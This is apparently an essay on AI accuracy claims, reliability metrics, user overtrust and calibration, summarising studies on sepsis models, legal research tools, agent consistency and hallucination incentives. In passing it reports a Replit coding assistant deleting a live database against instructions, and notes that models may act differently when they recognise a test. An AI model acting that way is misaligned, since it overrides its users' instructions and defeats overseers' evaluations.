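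A small group has little effect on an average. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. The younger group had just 54 of the 1,049 cases. If the model had missed all 54, its overall sensitivity would have dropped by less than two percentage points.

A language model may be less accurate for everyone in a particular place. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in an online journal for legal researchers, describes an experiment in which three general-purpose models were given the same legal scenarios for different cities. The models hallucinated in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably hallucinate less, but an Australian integrator still has reason to distrust an average from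 a mostly American test.

### Repeating the same task

A model can also succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve metrics for them.

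| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeating a task under the same conditions | Success or failure; types of action; order of actions; cost |
| Robustness | Coping with changes that shouldn't matter | Accuracy after tool faults; after changes of data format; after rewording of instructions |
| Predictability | Knowing when it is likely to fail | Calibration; discrimination; a score that combines the two |
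| Safety | Limiting harm | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of any breaches |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web research, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds and change bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer.

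One measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of runs. One solves the same 60% of tasks every time, so p is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in 60% of runs, so its consistency is 0.04. A test that runs each task once would score both agents at about 60%. But the integrator of the consistent agent could find out which tasks it fails and assign those to people. With the other agent, two airline customers could make the same request and get different answers.

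Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even the latest agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled faulty tools and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions made little difference to most of the leading models on τ-bench but caused marked drops for several on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search.

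The overall score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and different weights would give a different trend. It leaves out safety for a sensible reason, that an average could hide rare disasters, but safety is also one of the areas with the clearest progress. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Where possible, they turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than they were in these tests. The developers have since released stronger models.

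Agents will have to become more consistent as they become more accurate. Under the formula that Rabanser and colleagues use, an agent with accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. This suggests some force in the objection that more capable models will become reliable without separate work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. The formula also doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. The researchers mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an agent could do that once in a hundred tasks and still be 99% accurate.

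### Mistakes in the test

Benchmarks for agents have faulty answer keys too. Earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on these 26 than on the full set. The agents also seemed less overconfident, because the faulty key had marked some of their confident, correct answers as wrong.

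Other flaws make a model look better than it is. Public test questions can end up in the text that developers train models on, and a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found more than 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. The paper also points out that developers can publish only their best results. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An integrator can avoid some of these problems by testing on its own unpublished cases, as long as somebody checks the answers.

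### What a perfect score proves

Integrators that write their own tests often have few cases, and a perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the integrator can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. It would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure to support a claim of less than one error in 1,000. The same calculation applies when an integrator samples outputs to check an error budget.

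The rule also applies separately to each kind of input. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, ten of them from an unusual group, and the model gets all 1,000 right. The upper limit is 0.3% for inputs with the test's mix, but about 26% for the unusual group. (With so few trials, the shortcut gives 30%, which is a little too high.)

Running a model repeatedly on the same cases is not a substitute for testing it on new ones. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard warnings. On chemicals with two or more warnings, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, which suggests an upper limit of about 4% on its error rate. But it read only seven pages, ten times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed seven times on these chemicals, always on the same one, so the runs were clearly not independent. If the pages count as seven trials, the upper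 limit for GPT-5-mini is about 35%. The researchers give a similar warning about their whole experiment, in which 267 usable runs covered only nine chemicals.

### Legal research without hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which supply legal databases to American lawyers, sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the lawyer's question. A Thomson Reuters executive stated in 2024 that this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and some legal vendors promised "hallucination-free" citations.

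In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions to three of these tools and checked the answers by hand. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not drop any after seeing the results. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. According to LLRX, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% without a legal database, so the search step helped.

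The promise about citations may have meant only that every cited case exists, which is less than many lawyers assumed. An answer can cite only real cases and still be wrong. In one reply, for example, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, a real Supreme Court decision that the court had overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues complain that the vendors' marketing often leaves "hallucination" undefined, which makes such promises hard to check.

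The 17% and 33% error rates come from questions the researchers designed to expose weaknesses, so a lawyer who mostly asks simple questions would probably see fewer errors. This doesn't justify the claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations, which came with no information about the kinds of question it covered. Vendors could have answered the study by publishing error rates for the questions their customers typically ask.

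### How quickly the figures age

The legal study tested products from May 2024. In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that three other legal tools answered 78% to 81% of its questions correctly. ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%, according to LLRX. Vals AI used different products and questions, so the results don't show how much Lexis+ AI or Westlaw improved, but they make the older percentages a poor guide to the products a law firm can buy now.

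On some tasks, AI performance has improved greatly in about a year. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. A company that decided in 2025 that agents could not do this work should test them again. It should test the particular model it plans to use, because two other strong models in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

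Accuracy figures can also become too high, even if nobody changes the model, because its knowledge can go out of date. In an administrative law exam that LLRX describes, OpenAI's o3 relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court had abandoned the doctrine in June 2024, the month after o3's knowledge ended.

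## Overtrust and whether accuracy claims cause it

An inflated or outdated accuracy figure does no harm until somebody acts on it. Critics of AI marketing often assume that when a vendor advertises high accuracy, users believe it and stop checking the output. Each step is plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system is dependable, and reliance is acting on its output. John Lee and Katrina See made this distinction central to the study of automation in *Trust in Automation* (2004), which treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. A doctor who distrusts an AI scribe may still sign its notes unread because the waiting room is full, and a doctor who trusts it may rewrite every note because the hospital requires it.

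Experiments also show that how much people trust AI can differ from how much they rely on it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with help from an AI system, and their trust in it explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews along with some of the reviews. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, but the summaries still shifted their opinions of the products, sometimes by more than the reviews did. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore a weak guide to how people use it.

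Overtrust is trust higher than a system's reliability warrants. Overreliance is accepting its wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting its correct ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, is one cause of overreliance. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who will work with the result.

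Overreliance doesn't prove overtrust. Suppose an AI scribe gets the patient's street address right in 99 notes out of 100, and a doctor who knows this never checks the address. The doctor will accept a wrong address in one note in 100, even though the doctor's trust matches the scribe's reliability exactly. Skipping the check is probably sensible for addresses, but it wouldn't be for drug doses, where the harm from an error far outweighs the time saved.

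### From an accuracy claim to harm

The argument that accuracy claims cause harm has four premises:

1. The claim reaches the person who decides whether to accept an output.
2. A higher stated accuracy makes that person rely on the system more.
3. Experience with the system doesn't correct the person's trust.
4. People catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

If people catch fewer errors as errors become rarer, the argument applies even to true accuracy claims. A vendor could make its model much more accurate, yet patients or customers would see little of the benefit because people had stopped checking its output.

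### Who sees the claim

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that OpenAI often highlights accuracy when announcing models, and that Google did the same for Gemini 2.5. They argue that as models become more accurate, users may develop a false sense of certainty and give up useful checks. This is a policy argument, and they don't test it with an experiment.

The person who accepts or rejects an output is often not the person the vendor was addressing. A doctor who used Nabla's scribe in 2024 may never have heard of Whisper or read OpenAI's announcement. The hospital that chose the scribe is more likely to have seen an accuracy figure, but buyers don't always give accuracy much weight. In Ontario, it made up only 4% of a vendor's score. The claim could still influence the doctor indirectly, if the doctor assumes the hospital looked into it.

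People also seem to trust chatbots before anyone has told them how accurate they are. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions with an adviser, either a language model or another participant. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, they switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. Nobody had told them how accurate the adviser was, and the instructions warned that it might be wrong. Years of advertising, the model's fluent writing and earlier good answers from chatbots may each have contributed to this trust, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

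Warnings don't necessarily lower trust. Participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) read advisory texts with different disclaimers about AI, and generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. Their 378 trust ratings averaged 3.94 out of 5.

### Accuracy figures and reliance

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) provides the best evidence that a stated accuracy changes behaviour. In its largest experiment, 1,994 people in the United States read details of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some participants read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, while others got no figure. Every claim was true, because the researchers had built four models with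 those accuracies. All four made identical predictions on the 40 dates, so any difference in reliance between the groups came from the stated figure.

People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it modestly more often than people who read 60% or 70%, or saw no figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the result as agreement with the model in about 75% of final predictions when no accuracy was stated and about 80% when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Yin and colleagues paid some participants a ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction, but this made no detectable difference.

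Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. Stated accuracy then explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction, down from 6.1%. In a further experiment with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% still raised reliance after people had seen the model get everything right, but made no significant difference after they had seen it score 55%. In another, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues widened the gap in stated accuracy to 50% versus 90%, and it affected reliance even after people had seen the model score 55%.

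Relying more on a model with a better record is reasonable if the record applies to the cases at hand. It often doesn't when a vendor's test differs from a customer's work. People who read that the model was 95% accurate were using one that was right on 80% of the dates they saw. The figure increased their reliance on the model, but they didn't follow it blindly. They agreed with it in only about 80% of cases, which would have been too few if it had been 95% accurate.

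Other experiments disagree about how much a stated accuracy affects trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) asked people to detect deception with a model's help. They trusted its predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure, even though 50% is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. Trust was about 10% lower when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, so some people had probably not understood the number. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), by contrast, guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. A study by He and colleagues used analogies to explain a stated accuracy of 75% to people judging loan applications. The analogies did not help people rely on the system more appropriately, either in a first group of 281 or in a second group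 of 248.

All these experiments used models that give a short prediction, whereas a chatbot can argue for its answer. As of November 2026, Jones and colleagues knew of no study of persuasion by language models that had systematically varied the stated accuracy. A vendor's claim could have a larger effect on someone who uses a chatbot every day than Yin and colleagues measured, or it could have no noticeable effect because of everything else that person knows about chatbots.

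### What people learn from experience

Jones and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot teaches people how reliable it is. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

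Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer. The table gives the share who did so in the first three experiments.

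| Last question | Correct answers revealed? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

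The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 people, and the last two from a third experiment with 420. People who learned the correct answers relied much more on an adviser with a good record than on one with a bad record, but people who never learned them did not. The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance.

In the last two rows, the model's advice supported a wrong answer. The 67% are people who were sure of the right answer and gave it up because a previously reliable adviser disagreed. Among people who had received no feedback on the same kind of adviser, only 38% gave in. Participants could learn from feedback how reliable the adviser had been on average, but not when it would be wrong. I don't think they were foolish to trust it, since it had been right four times out of four.

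Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 83% of its answers if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They rated the always-wrong adviser as making more mistakes, yet 89% of them followed it on the last question. They seem to have doubted particular answers without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

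A fourth experiment, with 386 people, compared language models with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. When the model had a perfect record, 90% of people followed it on the last question, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. For the most part, trust in the model started high and fell when people saw it make mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary of the model and grow more trusting.

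The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance for all four experiments, but the results have limits. Participants in the first three were students at one American university. Only 203 of the 420 people in the third experiment had full conversations, while the rest saw a one-line hint, so each percentage in the last two rows of the table is based on about 50 people. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and each person had five short conversations in one sitting. The researchers had also told the model to persuade people of false answers, which is different from an unintended error. A doctor who uses a scribe for a year has more time and much more reason to learn its weaknesses.

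Whether that doctor learns probably depends on how often the doctor finds out if the AI was right. Most users get some feedback, but it is late, occasional and hard to interpret. Nabla's customers had almost none, because the tool had erased their recordings. Without reliable feedback, users can even draw the wrong conclusion from experience. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), participants worked with systems whose accuracy never changed. They thought that a system for finding objects in images was getting worse and that systems for sorting texts by topic were getting better.

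*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a reliable AI assistant becomes unreliable without warning. In the study, 917 people answered questions about short news and history videos over three rounds. Some could also use an assistant that had processed the videos. For part of that group, the assistant answered properly in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third.

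In that last round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the questions right. People with no assistant who skipped the relevant part of a longer video got about half right. Participants' confidence hardly varied between the groups, at around 4.5 out of 5. People who had watched the relevant part scored only five to nine percentage points lower than those who had no assistant. While the assistant was reliable, however, it had raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points for people who skipped the video. After two good rounds, participants had fair reason to expect a third, and they had nothing at stake that would make checking seem worth the time.

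### When errors become rare

Suppose a clinic uses an AI scribe that makes a serious error in 10% of its notes. The doctors know this, read carefully and catch 80% of the errors. The clinic then switches to a scribe that makes a serious error in 2% of its notes. After a few weeks of nearly perfect drafts, the doctors start to skim and catch only 10% of the errors.

| Per 1,000 notes | Old scribe | New scribe |
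|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 2 |
| Errors left in the record | 20 | 18 |

The new vendor can truthfully advertise 80% fewer errors, but the number of errors that reach the patient's record has fallen by only 10%. The rate of uncaught errors is

U = e(1 − d)

where e is the model's error rate and d is the share of errors that people catch. It was 2% with the old scribe and is 1.8% with the new one. If the doctors had kept catching 80%, it would have dropped to 0.4%.

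In this example the new scribe can't leave patients worse off, because it makes only as many errors in total as the doctors used to miss. A scribe that improved less could leave them worse off. If its error rate were 4% and the doctors caught 10% of the errors, 3.6% of notes would contain an uncaught error, nearly twice as many as before the upgrade. The doctors would save some time, which has value, but they probably didn't intend to accept more uncaught errors in exchange.

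There is good reason to expect detection to fall somewhat. Psychologists who study visual search have long known that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage, when targets are rare. But the drop in those experiments is usually much smaller than the invented drop from 80% to 10%, and reading a clinical note is a different task from searching an X-ray image.

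The video study offers some evidence closer to AI. From the first round to the third, the number of people who watched the relevant part of the video without asking the assistant fell by about 10% for short videos and 6% for longer ones, while more people asked the assistant and never watched. The good answers may have made people less careful, or they may have been getting tired. Møller and colleagues did not compare assistants with different error rates. When the assistant began to deceive people, the share who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for longer ones.

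People who trust an AI system more also tend to check it less. In *Show me the evidence*, people with more trust in the system made less use of the underlying evidence, and one participant with little trust explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. These are correlations across people, so they don't establish that a given person would check less if a system improved. Together with the research on visual search, they make a fall in detection likely, but a clinic would have to measure the size of that fall on its own notes.

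### The cost of too little trust

People can also do worse by trusting a good system too little. Yin and colleagues describe earlier experiments, by Dzindolet and others and by Dietvorst and others, in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than people did. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst's group later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly. In other experiments, however, people preferred advice they believed came from an algorithm to the same kind of advice from an expert.

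Accuracy claims can help people avoid poor AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let people make predictions themselves or hand them to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Labels showing each system's accuracy helped enough to make up for a doubling in the number of poor systems. But even when people had complete information about quality, they gave only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They ended up about 20% worse off than if they had handed over every prediction.

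Underreliance and overreliance can occur in the same task. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the rate of underreliance was about 41% and that of overreliance about 35%. He et al. suspect that people underrely because they overestimate their own ability, which would explain why understanding the system's accuracy better didn't change how people used it.

Experts make both mistakes too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physicians saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The wrong advice came from the model's own mistakes, not from errors the researchers had planted. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without help, so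 second thoughts may account for part of the gain.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%) and abandoned it in 17. They were more likely to abandon it when the model's sources seemed to support the model's answer. In another 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these cases (64.3%).

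The physicians therefore lost more than three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, although the two percentages are nearly identical. This happened because the model was right far more often than it was wrong, in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), as the study's counts imply. A physician who accepted every answer would have done better, on average, than the physicians who used their judgment.

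This is a serious problem for the view that overtrust can be fixed simply by making people more sceptical, but it isn't a good reason to stop checking. Counting right answers treats every mistake as equally bad, and mistakes on exam questions don't harm patients. If a clinic accepted every answer, nobody there would notice if the model got worse. Doctors need to know which answers to doubt, and they can't learn that from an average accuracy figure, even an honestly reported one.

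### Software that accepts every output

When a developer connects a model's output directly to another program, no person decides whether to rely on each output. The program acts on every output it can process, right or wrong, unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise. The only trust involved is that of the people who decided to connect the two.

An accuracy claim may matter more for integrators than for individual users, because one misplaced belief could have a much larger effect. In the speed-dating experiment, a high figure raised agreement with the model by about five percentage points. An integrator could rely on the same figure to decide whether to use the model for everything or for nothing. The experiment studied people predicting speed dates, though, so claims may not influence integrators in this way.

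In the invented office where the email-sorting software gets 12.4% of emails wrong, about 62 of every 1,000 emails would be misfiled if the software only suggested a folder and the staff caught half of its mistakes. If the integrator lets the software file the emails itself, d, the share of mistakes caught, falls to zero and the number misfiled rises to 124. Staff reviewing suggestions might grow suspicious after a bad week and check more closely, as people did in the experiments with feedback. The filing program will keep handling emails the same way until a developer adds a rule, such as one that sends any email containing the word "refund" to a person.

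## Signals that could match trust to reliability

To accept right outputs and question wrong ones, a person or program needs a signal that differs between the two. An average accuracy figure can't provide this because it is the same for every output. A rule that sends every email containing "refund" to a person does use a signal that varies, but a crude one, because the software may file most refund requests correctly and misfile plenty of other emails. The obvious signal to try is the model's own confidence, which most models will give as a percentage when asked. Developers can also calculate it from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers.

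### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with the frequency of being right, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. To measure the gap, researchers sort outputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total number, a_b is the share of the bin that is right, and c_b is the bin's average confidence. Perfect calibration gives 0.

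Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, which the sepsis studies applied to patients. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

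Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in output i, and y_i is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

Suppose three models each produce 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right, and the staff have time to check 200. Model A attaches 90% confidence to every output. Model B attaches 98% confidence to 800 outputs, of which 784 are right, and 58% to the other 200, of which 116 are right. Model C produces the same outputs as B but attaches 50% confidence where B attaches 98%, and 10% where B attaches 58%.

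| Model | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Errors found by checking the 200 least confident outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | About 20 |
| B | 0 | 0.86 | 0.064 | 84 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.295 | 84 |

Model A's confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help staff choose which outputs to check, so they pick 200 at random and find a fifth of the errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same point with a model that is always 60% confident, and argues that eliminating hallucinations in practice takes good discrimination as well as calibration.

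Model C has the worst Brier score of the three, but its confidence is as good as B's for finding errors. An integrator with a few hundred checked outputs could also recalibrate C's confidence by reading 50% as 98% and 10% as 58%. Recalibrating A wouldn't help separate right outputs from wrong ones, because A reports the same confidence for every output.

### Agents that predict their own success

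In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated at different stages the probability that the attempt would succeed. Before the attempt, this agent could read only the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the work done so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In another version of the final review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

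| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
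| AUC when told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The errors leaned toward overconfidence. On tasks that failed, 62% of the estimated chances of success were 70% or higher, while on tasks that succeeded, only 11% were below 30%. Estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work did, despite using less information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. But with only 100 tasks, the differences in AUC could be due to chance.

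The bug-hunting prompt produced the best-calibrated estimates of those made before or after the attempt. Compared with an ordinary review, it cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line addition that looked reasonable but failed. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

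Much of this improvement came from a general drop in confidence. For GPT, the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates by 11 percentage points on tasks that succeeded and 12 on tasks that failed, so it did nothing to separate them. A standard statistical adjustment to GPT's ordinary estimates, made without that prompt, reduced its calibration error to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on the failures, which would be useful, but the difference was not statistically significant. The mid-task estimates have the same weakness. GPT and Claude reached calibration errors of 0.19 with these estimates, lower than with the bug-hunting prompt, mainly because their confidence fell on both successful and failed attempts.

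An integrator would have done better using each model's average success rate for every task instead of these estimates. That constant estimate has a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores Kaddour and colleagues report for the agents' own estimates, including combinations of them, are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. A constant estimate can't distinguish failures from successes, though the agents could barely do so either.

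Calibration seems to be improving. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination improved on their customer-service benchmark but not on their web-research benchmark, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Both groups tested Claude Opus 4.5, so the age of the models can't fully explain why one result is so much more encouraging. I suspect task difficulty matters more. An agent that puts its chances at about 70% on every task will look well calibrated where it succeeds 70% of the time and very overconfident where it succeeds 27% of the time. If so, a calibration figure depends on the operational profile just as an accuracy figure does.

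Training can also change calibration without changing discrimination. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, but can lose that calibration in the later stages that turn them into assistants. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured the effect of one such later stage, preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers is marked as better. In four small open models, preference optimisation raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9 percentage points and left accuracy almost unchanged. After Moon rescaled the probabilities, neither calibration nor discrimination differed much from before that stage. This overconfidence is therefore like Model C's error in reverse,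 and an integrator can correct it using checked examples.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes hallucination partly to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model scores best by always guessing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

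Now suppose the grader deducts k points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, the grader sets

k = t/(1 − t)

A penalty of 1 creates a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 one of 75%, and a penalty of 9 one of 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want ordinary benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions, so that developers can see whether a model follows it.

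A public benchmark is unlikely to match the penalty for an error to the real harm, since that harm differs from one use to another. An integrator can set a penalty closer to the harm in its own use. If a clinic thinks one wrong dose in a note does as much harm as nine right ones do good, it would want an AI scribe to leave the dose blank unless it is at least 90% likely to be right.

The proof that guessing improves a model's expected score is simple and hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much of models' overconfidence comes from grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Their effect is indirect, because developers train models to score well on them. Kalai and colleagues also describe a separate cause that better grading would not remove, which is that some facts, such as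 birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays after the first stage of training.

Developers can also change the reward during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that gives a model one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If the model reports its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, avoids the calibration penalty but earns no reward.

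### Models that abstain

A penalty helps only if the model responds to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper that also repeats their earlier argument. Moon summarises the test. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

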